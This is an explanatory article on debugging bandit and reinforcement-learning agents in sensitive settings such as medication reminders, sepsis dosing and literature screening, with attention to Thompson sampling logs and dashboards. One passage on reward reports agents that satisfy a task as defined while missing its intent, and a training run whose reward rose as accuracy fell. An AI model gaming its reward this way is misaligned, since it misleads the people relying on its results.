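# Visual tools for debugging bandit and reinforcement-learning agents in sensitive decisions

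## Bandits, reinforcement learning and the purpose of visual debugging

Bandit and reinforcement-learning agents are programs that choose actions repeatedly and learn from the results. The agent receives each result as a number, called the reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect as much reward as it can. Websites use such agents to pick articles and advertisements. Other agents pick health messages or drug doses, where a fault can hurt someone. In visual debugging, a developer looks for such faults by plotting the agent's inputs, computations, choices and rewards, and comparing the plots with what the agent should have done. The charts range from a single line of total reward to dashboards that show every decision.

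### From reminder messages to intensive care

A bandit is the simplest of these agents. Suppose a clinic texts each patient in the evening about the next morning's tablet, and has two messages to choose from. Message A is a plain reminder, and message B adds the number of doses the patient took last week. The reward is 1 if the patient opens the pill bottle the next morning and 0 if not. The two messages are called the agent's arms, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". At the start, nobody knows how often either message works. The agent also can't compare them on the same evening, because in the basic problem it observes a reward only for the arm it chose (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*).

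The agent therefore has to divide its choices between exploitation, sending the message that currently looks best, and exploration, sending another one to learn more about it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes what can happen to a "greedy" agent that only exploits. The agent has three arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and it starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. By chance it tries the worst arm first and gets two successes. The estimate for that arm rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing it. As the agent gathers more results, the estimate settles towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent is unlikely to switch to a better arm.

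Before it chooses an action, a contextual bandit receives facts about the current case, called the context, such as the patient's age or number of medicines. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, because a message that works for one patient may do nothing for another. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial close to the clinic example. The researchers gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes pill bottles with electronic caps. For 29 of them, a program chose a daily text based on their characteristics, their adherence so far and the messages they had already received. Over six months, their adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment, than that of the 31 who got no messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).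 Because the comparison was with no messages, the trial cannot separate the benefit of a well-chosen text from the benefit of any text.

In a contextual bandit, today's action has no influence on which case comes next. Full reinforcement learning drops that assumption. For a patient in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the state is the description of the patient at one moment (blood pressure, laboratory values, drugs already given), and the action is a dose, which partly determines the state an hour later. An episode is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as one patient's stay. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, consider sepsis a strong candidate for this kind of agent because its treatment takes many steps under constant monitoring. The AI Clinician,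 which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, is a well-known attempt.

An action in such a setting may look bad now and pay off later, or the reverse. The agent therefore works with action values. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

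The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. A wrong discount factor is a realistic bug. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a benchmark of deliberately broken agents. One candidate fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A reward three steps away then counts as 0.027 instead of 0.97, so the agent favors small early rewards over larger later ones.

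### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a way of mixing exploration with exploitation. It dates from 1933, when its inventor proposed it for clinical trials that compare two treatments. The agent keeps a posterior for each arm: a probability distribution over the arm's unknown success rate, given the data so far. People often call this the agent's belief. When every result is a success or a failure, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, and its density at a success rate $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it narrows as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so an agent that starts there treats every success rate as equally likely. From that start $\alpha$ is always the number of successes plus 1 and $\beta$ the number of failures plus 1, which is how *Mathematical methods of reinforcement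 learning* (2026) sets out the algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one random value from each arm's Beta distribution.
2. Choose the arm with the highest draw.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Add 1 to the chosen arm's $\alpha$ after a success, or to its $\beta$ after a failure. Leave the other arms unchanged.

Here are two possible rounds for the clinic, with invented draws.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
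|---|---|---|
| Belief about A before | Beta(1, 1), mean 0.50 | Beta(1, 1), mean 0.50 |
| Belief about B before | Beta(1, 1), mean 0.50 | Beta(2, 1), mean 0.67 |
| Draws | A 0.42, B 0.71 | A 0.64, B 0.38 |
| Message sent | B | A |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Belief about A after | Beta(1, 1), mean 0.50 | Beta(1, 2), mean 0.33 |
| Belief about B after | Beta(2, 1), mean 0.67 | Beta(2, 1), mean 0.67 |

In round 2 the agent sent message A, which had the lower mean, and the patient missed a dose. With the agent's two beliefs at that point, A's draw beats B's one time in three, so the choice doesn't indicate a bug, though someone who saw only the means might suspect one. After the failure, A's chance of beating B drops to one in six.

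As the agent gathers more data, it explores more selectively. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, 400 of 1,000 and 2 of 5. Thompson sampling chooses the first about 82% of the time, the second practically never and the third about 18% of the time. After 1,000 tries, the second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third has been tried so few times that it might still be the best.

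### What makes a setting sensitive

That 18% is harmless when the arms are advertisements, but when they are treatments, each exploratory choice gives a particular person an option that looks worse at the time, partly for the sake of people who come later. This conflict is old in medicine, and *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes it as a clash between exploration and the duty to treat each patient as well as possible. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) makes the same point about lending and criminal justice. Doctors face the conflict in ordinary practice too, since a doctor who never tries anything new learns nothing about the alternatives. With an agent, however, a program makes the choice at random, often with nobody watching.

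Whether the harm is reversible matters at least as much. A poorly chosen reminder leads to one missed tablet, and the agent can try again the next evening. By contrast, Baek and Farias (2021) note in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that a wrong dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, can do severe harm, and that the right dose varies between patients by up to a factor of ten. In intensive care, a bad action also changes the states that follow, so one error may limit what any later action can achieve.

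Medical literature screening is also sensitive, though less obviously than these examples because no patient is directly involved. An agent helps researchers decide which papers to read next for a systematic review, and each relevant paper counts as a success. If the researchers stop before they get to an important trial, the review may reach the wrong conclusion about a treatment, and doctors who rely on it have no way of noticing the gap.

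### What a total-reward or regret curve leaves out

The usual picture of a bandit's performance is a curve of total reward, or of regret. Regret is the reward the agent gave up by not always choosing the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the success rate of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen in round $t$, then

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

The regret formula requires the true success rates, which a developer knows only in a simulation. For an agent in use, the developer must estimate regret or use total reward instead.

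Suppose the clinic's developer makes a mistake in step 4 and adds successes to $\beta$ and failures to $\alpha$. This is easy to do, and the December 2025 version of Murphy's overview prints the update with the same two counts swapped. The agent now learns to prefer the worse message. If the true success rates are 0.60 and 0.55, the mistake loses at most five successes in a hundred patients, while chance alone moves the total by about five either way. The reward curve still climbs, and after a hundred patients nobody could tell from it whether the agent was broken. A chart of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shows the bug in the first round, when a success raises $\beta$ instead of $\alpha$.

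Total regret also doesn't show how the losses from exploration are divided among groups of patients. Baek and Farias construct a small case with two groups and three arms. Arm 1 is open to both groups and is the worst option for each. Group A can also get arm 2, and group B can also get arm 3, which is the best of all. If the success rates are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, trying arm 1 gives up 0.1 for a patient in group A and 0.3 for one in group B. An agent that already knows how good arms 2 and 3 are therefore minimizes total regret by doing all its exploring on group A, and group B benefits from the knowledge without giving up anything. This agent has the best regret curve, and the unfairness is visible only when somebody splits the record by group. In a case study on warfarin data, Baek and Farias spread the gains from learning more evenly across groups with a small increase in total regret.

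Averages over many simulated runs similarly hide the very bad ones, which matter to a hospital because it gets only one run. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that algorithms tuned to minimise expected regret necessarily have a heavy-tailed distribution of regret, so very bad runs are rare but much more common than a smooth average curve suggests.

Sometimes the data plotted in the curve are wrong. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe using contextual bandits on the news site MSN, where editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the agent. They warn that a typical logging system records only the editors' choice. Clicks keep arriving and the curve looks normal, but the agent is learning from choices it never made. Early in the project, the team couldn't find the cause of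 one faulty model until it could replay live runs exactly.

Reward can also measure the wrong thing. The surveys of odd behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) include many agents that satisfied the task as defined but missed what their designers intended. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a language-model training run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the clinic, the bottle cap records openings, but a patient can open the bottle without taking the medicine. A step-by-step view helps when it shows the reward beside independent evidence of what happened, such as a refill date or a blood test. Showing only the agent's arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic would be correct.

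### Four questions and three kinds of user

People use a display like this to answer four questions. "Is the agent working as built?" is about whether the program chose the option with the highest draw and added 1 to the right count. An agent can pass this check even if its reward was badly chosen. "Why this choice?" is about a single decision, such as message A in round 2. The agent chose A because its draw of 0.64 beat B's 0.38, although B had the higher mean.

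To answer "What is it doing over time?", a reader has to look at a longer run of actions. The clinic's agent might gradually start sending everybody the same message, or an intensive-care agent might hold back a drug for six hours and then give a large dose. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish why an agent took one action from what it is working to achieve. Agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who reads explanations of them one at a time may never see the plan.

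The remaining question, "How far can it be relied on?", concerns people the agent has not yet treated. TS-Insight, a dashboard for Thompson sampling by Vares, Durant and colleagues (2025), addresses it narrowly by marking when a draw falls outside the most probable part of the agent's belief. Deciding whether to deploy the agent also requires an estimate, with a margin of error, of how well it will do on new cases. A chart of past choices, however detailed, cannot provide that estimate on its own.

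What a tool should show also depends on who is using it. Developers, who build and repair the agent, can open the code and rerun it. They want detail, and most existing tools serve them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes four of the five visual toolkits it covers as designed for experts who are debugging. Operators keep a finished agent in service. In the clinic, they would be the programme staff who check that messages go out and pill-bottle data come in, and who can switch to a fallback, a procedure agreed in advance for when the agent fails. They need to notice trouble quickly and may have no access to the code.

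Professionals who act on the agent's advice, such as a doctor choosing a dose or a researcher screening papers, have little time, but they have information about the case that the agent lacks. Frommeyer and colleagues doubt that clinicians can really use a tool without knowing which inputs it used or which reward it was designed to maximize. Still, these professionals may need a different display from the developer's. Gyevnar and Towers caution that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help an end user judge how much to trust the agent. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends detailed, actionable explanations for developers and simpler, narrative ones for end users. A developer can use a bar chart of Thompson sampling's draws to confirm that the agent chose the option with the tallest bar. A doctor who sees a bar at 0.95 could easily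 think the treatment works 95% of the time, when the bar shows one random draw from a distribution of plausible success rates that may be based on five patients.

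## Recording decisions and checking the update rule

A visual debugging tool can only show data that was saved. Developers call this data a trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's observations, beliefs, actions and rewards. They need to plan what the trace will contain before the agent starts running, because some of the information at each choice exists only briefly in the computer's memory.

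### What a trace should hold

In the README of TS-Insight's public repository, Vares and colleagues ask for a log with one entry per step. Each entry records the step number, the chosen arm and the reward, along with every arm's posterior draw and its counts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from before the update. Developers need the draws for all the arms to check whether the chosen arm's draw was the highest. The format doesn't require the random seed, the probability of each choice or the version of the code.

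That is enough to check the arithmetic of a simple bandit, but a clinical trial needs more. In the Oralytics trial, an agent decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt about brushing their teeth. The main trial had 70 participants for 70 days each, for a total of 9,800 decisions. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) list what the team saved: states, actions, rewards, action probabilities, random seeds, code changes and versions, and the raw sensor data behind each reward. Because the agent keeps learning during the trial, they also recommend numbering and saving every policy update, along with the data used for it.

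In round 2 of the clinic example, the agent sent message A and the patient missed a dose. Such a trace would hold the following for that round.

| Item | Entry for round 2 | If nobody saved it |
|---|---|---|
| State | None for a plain bandit; a contextual one might use the doses taken last week | Often lost, because late data change the database |
| Belief before the choice | A Beta(1, 1), B Beta(2, 1) | Recomputable from the starting counts, the update rule and all earlier actions and rewards |
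| Draws | A 0.64, B 0.38 | Recomputable only with the seed, the same code and the same order of random calls |
| Action probabilities | A 1/3, B 2/3 | Recomputable from the belief and the code that ran that day |
| Action | A | Lost |
| Reward | 0, with the times at which the cap opened | Lost without the raw readings |
| Random seed | The integer that started the random-number generator | Lost |
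| Code version | The identifier of the exact release | Hard to establish after a fix in mid-trial |
| Data used in the update | The result of round 2 | Hard to establish, because late records join the database |

### Why some items cannot be rebuilt

The state an agent used can't be reliably rebuilt from the final database, because some data arrives after the decision. Suppose a pill bottle uploads Monday's opening on Wednesday. On Tuesday the agent treated Monday's dose as missing, but a state rebuilt from the final database would include the opening. Oralytics deliberately planned some decisions before all the data was available. Each time the agent chose, it also produced a schedule for the days ahead, in case the participant's phone failed to fetch a new one. For the first two weeks after the current day, it filled in the unknown parts of the state with guesses, such as the latest brushing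 average. Beyond that it used a fixed probability of 0.5. A trace needs to mark these scheduled entries, since the fixed 0.5 doesn't reflect anything the agent had learned.

When recent data arrived late or malformed, the Oralytics agent stored the data without learning from them. The final database therefore includes records that did not affect the agent's model at the time. Identifying them requires a list of the records used in each update.

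Action probabilities are recomputable in principle. For a bandit with two arms, Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, derive an exact formula for the chance that one arm's draw beats the other's, including when the counts are not whole numbers. With more arms, a developer can repeat the draws a few thousand times and count. In Oralytics the calculation has more parts. The agent's belief is a normal distribution over a list of weights $\tilde\beta$, and multiplying the weights by the state $s$ gives the estimated benefit of a prompt. The probability of sending one is

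$$\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho(s^{\top}\tilde\beta)\right], \qquad \tilde\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

where $\rho$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result within fixed limits above 0 and below 1. To repeat this, a developer needs the state, the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ from the latest update, and the version of $\rho$ that was running. Trella and colleagues give the example of an operating-system update that breaks the code and forces a change during the trial, after which the old probabilities may be hard to reconstruct. The probability is also an input to the agent's next update, so an error in rebuilding it would carry over into the rebuilt beliefs. And off-policy evaluation, which estimates how another policy would have done on the same records, commonly relies on it.

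Draws are the hardest item to reproduce later. A saved seed reproduces them only if the program makes every random call in the original order, and a different version of a software library may produce different numbers from the same seed. Saving the draws themselves means storing one number per arm per step.

A log of rewards should include the raw measurements used to compute them. In Oralytics, the reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for prompting too much, while the trial's main analysis concerned brushing quality alone. If the sensor readings are saved, the team can analyse either, and can test a different reward if the original turns out to be badly chosen.

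### Checking the choice and the counts

With a full trace, a developer can verify a Thompson sampling agent mostly by arithmetic. The developer first checks that the chosen arm had the highest draw, as A did in round 2. If the log showed that the agent chose B in that round, one likely cause would be code that compares the means instead of the draws, which makes the agent greedy.

This check doesn't work for every agent that uses Thompson sampling. The Oralytics agent computes a probability $\pi$ and then uses it to choose randomly between two actions. Its developer has to recompute $\pi$, compare it with the saved value, and use the seed to confirm the random choice.

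Each update should add 1 to the correct count of the chosen arm and change nothing else. TS-Insight's log holds the counts before each update, so the result of update 2 appears in entry 3. The last update has no following entry, so a developer who wants to check it must save the final counts separately.

TS-Insight gives each arm a row with two plots for this purpose. The evidence-count plot draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as lines over time. The barcode has a stroke at each step where the agent chose that arm, blue for a success and orange for a failure. The developer picks a stroke and looks at the lines directly above it. Vares and colleagues do this for a literature-screening run in which each arm is a strategy for picking the next paper. At step 235, arm 8's barcode has a blue stroke because the strategy found a relevant paper, and the arm's $\alpha$ rises at the same step.

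Mistakes in the counts have recognisable shapes:

- If the code swaps the counts, $\beta$ rises above a blue stroke.
- If the reward never reaches the agent, there is a stroke but neither line moves.
- If the code credits the wrong arm, the stroke is in one row and the rise is in another.

A reader also has to know when the agent updates its policy. Oralytics did so once a week, on Sundays, so a plot of its beliefs would stay flat between updates and then jump, even if the agent were working correctly. The evidence-count plot wouldn't work for Oralytics, which has no $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Vares and colleagues exclude contextual bandits from the tool's scope. The equivalent check is to refit the model on the saved data and compare the result with the saved belief.

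Neither plot can reveal a wrong choice, because neither contains the draws. For that, TS-Insight has belief bands and a snapshot of single steps.

### Discounted Thompson sampling

Plain Thompson sampling assumes that each arm's success rate stays the same. If patients grow tired of a message that has worked 600 times in 1,000, the agent needs hundreds of failures before its estimate falls much. Discounted Thompson sampling, which Raj and Kalyani proposed for this problem, shrinks old evidence by a factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, before it adds the new result. This evidence discount is separate from the discount factor for future rewards, although both usually have the symbol $\gamma$. For the chosen arm, with reward $r$ equal to 1 or 0, the update is

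$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (1 - r)$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a result loses half its weight in 13 or 14 updates.

Discounting changes what a correct update looks like on the chart. After a success, an $\alpha$ of 3 rises to 3.85, but an $\alpha$ of 18 rises only to 18.1. An $\alpha$ of 20 stays the same, because discounting removes exactly as much as the success adds. In general, the ceiling on $\alpha$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The blue strokes of a very successful arm therefore sit under an almost flat $\alpha$ line, which a developer could easily mistake for a missing update. In that case, $\beta$ shows the update more clearly, because it drops by 5% at each success.

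Checking that evidence shrinks "as specified" also requires knowing $\gamma$. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Qi, Wang and Zhu, 2023) studies a version with normal distributions and suggests $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B/T}$ for $T$ rounds divided into $B$ stable periods. With five periods in 2,000 rounds, $\gamma$ is 0.95. Nobody knows how often patients' habits will change, so developers tend to tune the value. For *AutoDiscover* (2025), the master's thesis behind the screening agent, Vares searched between 0.88 and 1 separately for each of 26 collections of papers. A count can reach at most about 8 when $\gamma$ is 0.88, and 100 when it is 0.99. TS-Insight reads $\gamma$ from an optional configuration file, so a log without that file doesn't directly record one of the agent's most influential settings.

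### What happens to an arm that the agent leaves idle

The formula above covers the chosen arm, but published descriptions of this agent differ on what happens to the other arms' counts. In the TS-Insight paper, Vares and colleagues multiply the counts of all arms by $\gamma$ before each update, whereas in the equations of *AutoDiscover*, Vares shrinks only the counts of the arm just chosen.

Consider an arm with a success count of 3 and a failure count of 9, which the agent then ignores for 20 steps with $\gamma = 0.95$. Under the all-arms rule, both counts shrink by the factor $0.95^{20} \approx 0.358$. The mean stays the same, since it depends only on the ratio of the counts. The standard deviation grows, because

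$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}}$$

and the sum in the denominator has fallen from 12 to 4.3. The table adds a variant from Raj and Kalyani, who discount the observed results but leave the starting belief alone. For that row, 1 of the 3 and 1 of the 9 belong to the starting belief, Beta(1, 1).

| Rule | $\alpha$ after 20 idle steps | $\beta$ after 20 idle steps | Mean | Standard deviation |
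|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the idle period | 3.00 | 9.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Only the chosen arm shrinks | 3.00 | 9.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| All arms shrink | 1.08 | 3.23 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| All arms shrink, starting belief kept | 1.72 | 3.87 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

An evidence-count plot shows two horizontal lines between strokes under the first rule. The lines fall under the all-arms rule, steeply at first and then more gently.

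The choice of rule affects how often the agent retries an idle arm and how many past results it retains. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that its best arm succeeds half the time. The idle arm gets another try only if its draw exceeds 0.5. The chance of that stays at about 3% per step if only the chosen arm's counts shrink, but reaches about 12% after 20 idle steps under the all-arms rule. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the all-arms rule leaves the agent with the equivalent of 20 results in the long run, divided among all its arms. AutoDiscover's agent has nine arms, so each would have about two results on average. Under the other rule, each arm can keep up to 20.

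The best update rule depends on why success rates change. If a message loses its effect through repetition, its success rate changes only when the agent sends it, so the agent can reasonably keep its evidence on idle arms. If the season or the patients change, evidence on every arm goes out of date. Raj and Kalyani point out that an older method, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, discounts only the arm it plays, so if the best arm stays as good as ever while a formerly worse one overtakes it, the agent has no reason to try the other arm again. AutoDiscover seems to have the second kind of problem. It retrains its model of the literature after every ten labelled papers, which can alter how well most of the nine strategies work, including those it hasn't used lately. By that reasoning, the agent should shrink all its counts.

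The agent probably reduced the counts of arms it did not choose. In a later chapter of the thesis, Vares uses TS-Insight to inspect a run and describes the failure count of arm 8 falling while the agent was not choosing that arm. Under the thesis's equations, that count would stay constant. Vares also mentions a lower bound on the counts, which prevents division by zero and doesn't appear in those equations. The bound matters for arms that stay idle for a long time. If both counts have the same minimum, they eventually become equal and the mean moves to 0.5, whatever the arm's record.

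The README of the public repository doesn't resolve the conflict, because Vares and colleagues designed the dashboard to read logs from any Thompson sampling program, and the update rule belongs to the program that writes the log. However, the repository includes sample logs from this same collection of papers. Readers can check the rule in a log by finding an arm that the agent did not choose at some step and dividing its $\alpha$ in the next entry by its $\alpha$ in the present one. If the ratio is 1, only the chosen arm's counts shrink. If it equals $\gamma$, the counts of every arm shrink together. If it lies in between, the program probably doesn't shrink the starting belief or has reached its lower bound.

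Keeping the starting belief out of the discount matters when successes are rare, as relevant papers are. Suppose a strategy starts at Beta(1, 1) and fails 20 times in a row. Plain Thompson sampling then puts its mean at 0.045. Applying $\gamma = 0.95$ to everything lowers the mean to 0.026, because the discount also shrinks the 1 that stands for an imagined early success. Discounting should reduce the effect of old failures, but here it produces a lower estimate than not discounting at all. Raj and Kalyani's version, which leaves the starting belief undiscounted, gives 0.067.

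### Where an automatic test does better than an eye

Vares calls the falling lines "definitive proof" that the agent down-weights old evidence correctly. They do prove that counts on idle arms shrink, but not by how much, and they contradict the rule that the thesis gives. A short program could have compared each logged count with the value that the equations predict:

$$\alpha_{k,t+1} = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\alpha_{k,t} + r_t & \text{if the agent chose arm } k \\ \alpha_{k,t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

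The test would have failed at the first idle arm. A person would then have had to decide whether the code or the equation was wrong, because a test can't show which.

Small numerical errors are hard to see on a chart. Starting from an $\alpha$ of 3, a success should give 3.85. If the code adds the success before discounting, the result is 3.80. If two parts of the program both apply the discount, it is 3.71. These values look the same on a chart whose axis runs to 20. The double discount becomes visible on an idle arm, where $\alpha$ drops to 0.39 after 20 steps instead of 1.08. The order of operations has no effect on an idle arm, because nothing is added to it. A test with a tolerance of 0.001 detects both errors at the first success.

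Some faults pass all the checks described so far. Suppose the code keeps the right counts but swaps them when it takes the draw, so that an arm with a belief of Beta(3, 9) gets draws from Beta(9, 3). The chosen arm still has the highest draw, and the counts still update correctly after each reward. A developer can find this fault by calculating each draw's percentile within the logged belief. Over many steps, a correct program produces percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The faulty program produces far too many near 100 for this arm, because its draws centre on 0.75 instead of 0.25. The test must include draws from the arms that weren't chosen, because the chosen draws tend to be high even in a correct program.

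Tests are also better than charts for finding missing values. One blank field among 9,800 decisions is hard to see on a chart, and the value may be impossible to recover by the time someone needs it. The Oralytics team therefore had its software check during the trial whether the database had saved each value, and email the engineers if it had not.

Plots are more useful for faults that nobody thought to test for. Vares expects developers to use the barcode to spot long runs of one arm, long gaps in another, and changes in which arm the agent favours. The evidence counts can show when a discount is so strong that evidence fades before it can accumulate. Vares predicts that people will find a wrong discount faster with the dashboard than with raw logs, and outlines a timed experiment to test this, but reports no results.

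A long gap in an arm's barcode can be a sign of a problem that a test of the update rule will miss. The agent may have stopped choosing the arm because it is bad. But if the arm's counts are also flat, and the agent last tried it before the patients or the season changed, the agent is relying on old evidence that its rule never discounts. The developer may then need to change the rule, even if every draw, choice and count in the log is correct.

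## Explaining one choice by a bandit

TS-Insight has two displays for developers who want to know why the agent picked a particular arm at a particular step, even when they find nothing wrong in the log. The snapshot view shows each arm's posterior mean and posterior draw at one step. The belief-band plot follows a single arm over time. It shades the success rates that are most probable under the agent's belief and marks each draw, so the developer can see whether the draw fell in the shaded range.

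### Step 228 of a screening run

Vares and colleagues demonstrate both displays on the same literature-screening run as the barcode, with nine arms and papers that experts had already labelled. At step 228, arm 8 had the highest mean, so a greedy agent would have chosen it. This agent chose arm 7 because that arm's draw was close to 1.0, the highest of all the arms. The paper was relevant, the mean of arm 7 rose sharply, and the agent chose that arm more often afterwards.

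Vares and colleagues call a choice exploitation if the chosen arm has the highest mean, and exploration otherwise, so step 228 counts as exploration. The label is easy to read off the chart, but it is crude. In the clinic's first round both messages have a mean of 0.50, so either choice would count as exploitation, although the agent has no results for either message. Choosing an arm with a mean of 0.499 over one with 0.500 counts as exploration, although the agent gives up almost nothing. At step 228 the program drew nine random numbers and took the highest. It had no plan to try arm 7, although Vares's thesis describes the step as "a deliberate act of exploration". The success doesn't show that the choice was good either, since one relevant paper is compatible with almost any success rate.

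The snapshot uses a logarithmic scale, which keeps small success rates legible when relevant papers are rare. The distance from 0.01 to 0.02 is therefore the same as the distance from 0.4 to 0.8, so readers need the numbers rather than the bars to tell how much the agent gave up.

The demonstration is preliminary, and Vares and colleagues leave formal user studies to future work. They limit the tool to Thompson sampling and close variants, such as versions that discount old results or keep only recent ones. They exclude contextual bandits, combinatorial bandits (which choose several arms together) and non-Bayesian agents such as UCB. UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimate and picks the arm with the highest total, so there is no random draw to show.

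### The draw, the probability and the evidence

In round 2 of the clinic example, a patient got message A. This choice has several correct explanations. A had the higher draw. Given its beliefs, the agent would send A one time in three. The agent had also recorded one success for B and no results for A.

The draw helps a developer check the program, but it shows anyone else only that a random number was high. It contains no information about the patient or the messages. With another seed, the agent would probably have sent B to the same patient on the same evening.

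The probability of one in three accounts for every draw the agent might have made. *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit* (2026) uses the usual name, "probability matching", for the principle that the agent chooses each arm with a probability equal to the chance that the arm is best, given the agent's current belief. So one in three is both the probability that the agent sends A in this position and the probability, on the evidence so far, that A is the better message.

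Operators can use the rate to spot faults without reading any code. Suppose the clinic sends 300 messages, each with a one-third probability of being A. About 100 should be A, and anything from 84 to 116 is within normal variation. If 150 are A, there is a fault somewhere between the agent and the phones. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that researchers should treat randomization probabilities as part of the policy they report, along with the rules on when the agent may act and how much it may burden people, rather than as hidden implementation details.

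The probability doesn't show how much evidence the agent has. If A had worked 591 times in 1,000 and B 600 times in 1,000, the agent would also send A about one time in three. Both messages would then be well tested and almost equally good, so the choice would hardly matter, whereas in round 2 one of them was untested. A doctor or a patient would want to know which of these situations they are in, and they need the evidence counts to tell.

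*Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) argues that people are more likely to follow a recommended coping strategy if they understand why the program recommends it, and that clinicians need to see which observations, such as more use at night, raised a risk estimate. A plain bandit treats every patient alike, so it has no such observations to show. An honest explanation for the patient in round 2 might read: "The program is still comparing two messages. It has one result for the other message and none for this one, and it chose this one partly by chance." The patient could then object or ask for the other message. "Message A had the highest score" is also true, but most patients would take it to mean that the program had found A to be better.

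### How often a draw should fall outside the band

Vares and colleagues treat a draw outside the shaded band as a rare event and a sign of high uncertainty, even though the band holds only 50% of the probability. The thesis gives 95% as an example when it describes the design, but uses 50% in its own account of step 228. Users can change the setting.

For a single arm, a correct program's draws fall outside a 50% band half the time and outside a 95% band one time in 20. But a developer who inspects a choice sees the draw of the arm that won, and that arm won because its draw was high.

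To see how much this matters, suppose that $K$ arms all have the same symmetric belief. Replace each draw by its percentile within that belief, which in a correct program is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A band that holds a share $h$ of the probability then covers the percentiles from $(1-h)/2$ to $(1+h)/2$, written as fractions. The winning draw is below the top edge only if all $K$ draws are, and below the bottom edge only if all $K$ are below that. Therefore

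$$P(\text{winning draw outside}) = 1 - \left(\frac{1+h}{2}\right)^{K} + \left(\frac{1-h}{2}\right)^{K}$$

With nine arms and a 50% band, this is $1 - 0.75^9 + 0.25^9$, or about 0.92. With a 95% band, it is $1 - 0.975^9 + 0.025^9$, or about 0.20.

| Number of equal arms | Winning draw outside a 50% band | Winning draw outside a 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 59% | 7% |
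| 5 | 76% | 12% |
| 9 | 92% | 20% |

With two arms the rates are the same as for one, so a developer who tries the plot on a two-arm example won't notice the problem. With nine arms and a 50% band, a winning draw inside the band is unusual. When beliefs differ between arms, the rate also depends on how the arms compare. An arm far ahead of the rest wins with ordinary draws, while an arm with a low mean usually needs an extreme one. At step 228 arm 7 had to beat eight other arms, including one with a higher mean, so once it had won, its draw was almost certain to be outside the 50% band.

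The flag is also a poor measure of uncertainty because, by definition, half of an arm's draws fall outside its 50% band whether the belief is wide or narrow. For example, a new arm with a belief of Beta(1, 1) has a 50% band from 0.25 to 0.75. A draw of 0.6 falls inside that band and triggers no warning, although the agent has no evidence about the arm. For an arm with 600 successes in 1,000 tries, a draw of 0.64 falls outside the 95% band, although the data determine the success rate to within about three percentage points.

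Vares suggests in the thesis that a supervisor could set the band to 90% for a risk-averse strategy or to 25% to encourage exploration. But as Vares describes the algorithm, the setting changes only the shading, because the agent picks the highest draw regardless of the band's width. Widening the band to 90% would also give a cautious supervisor fewer warnings.

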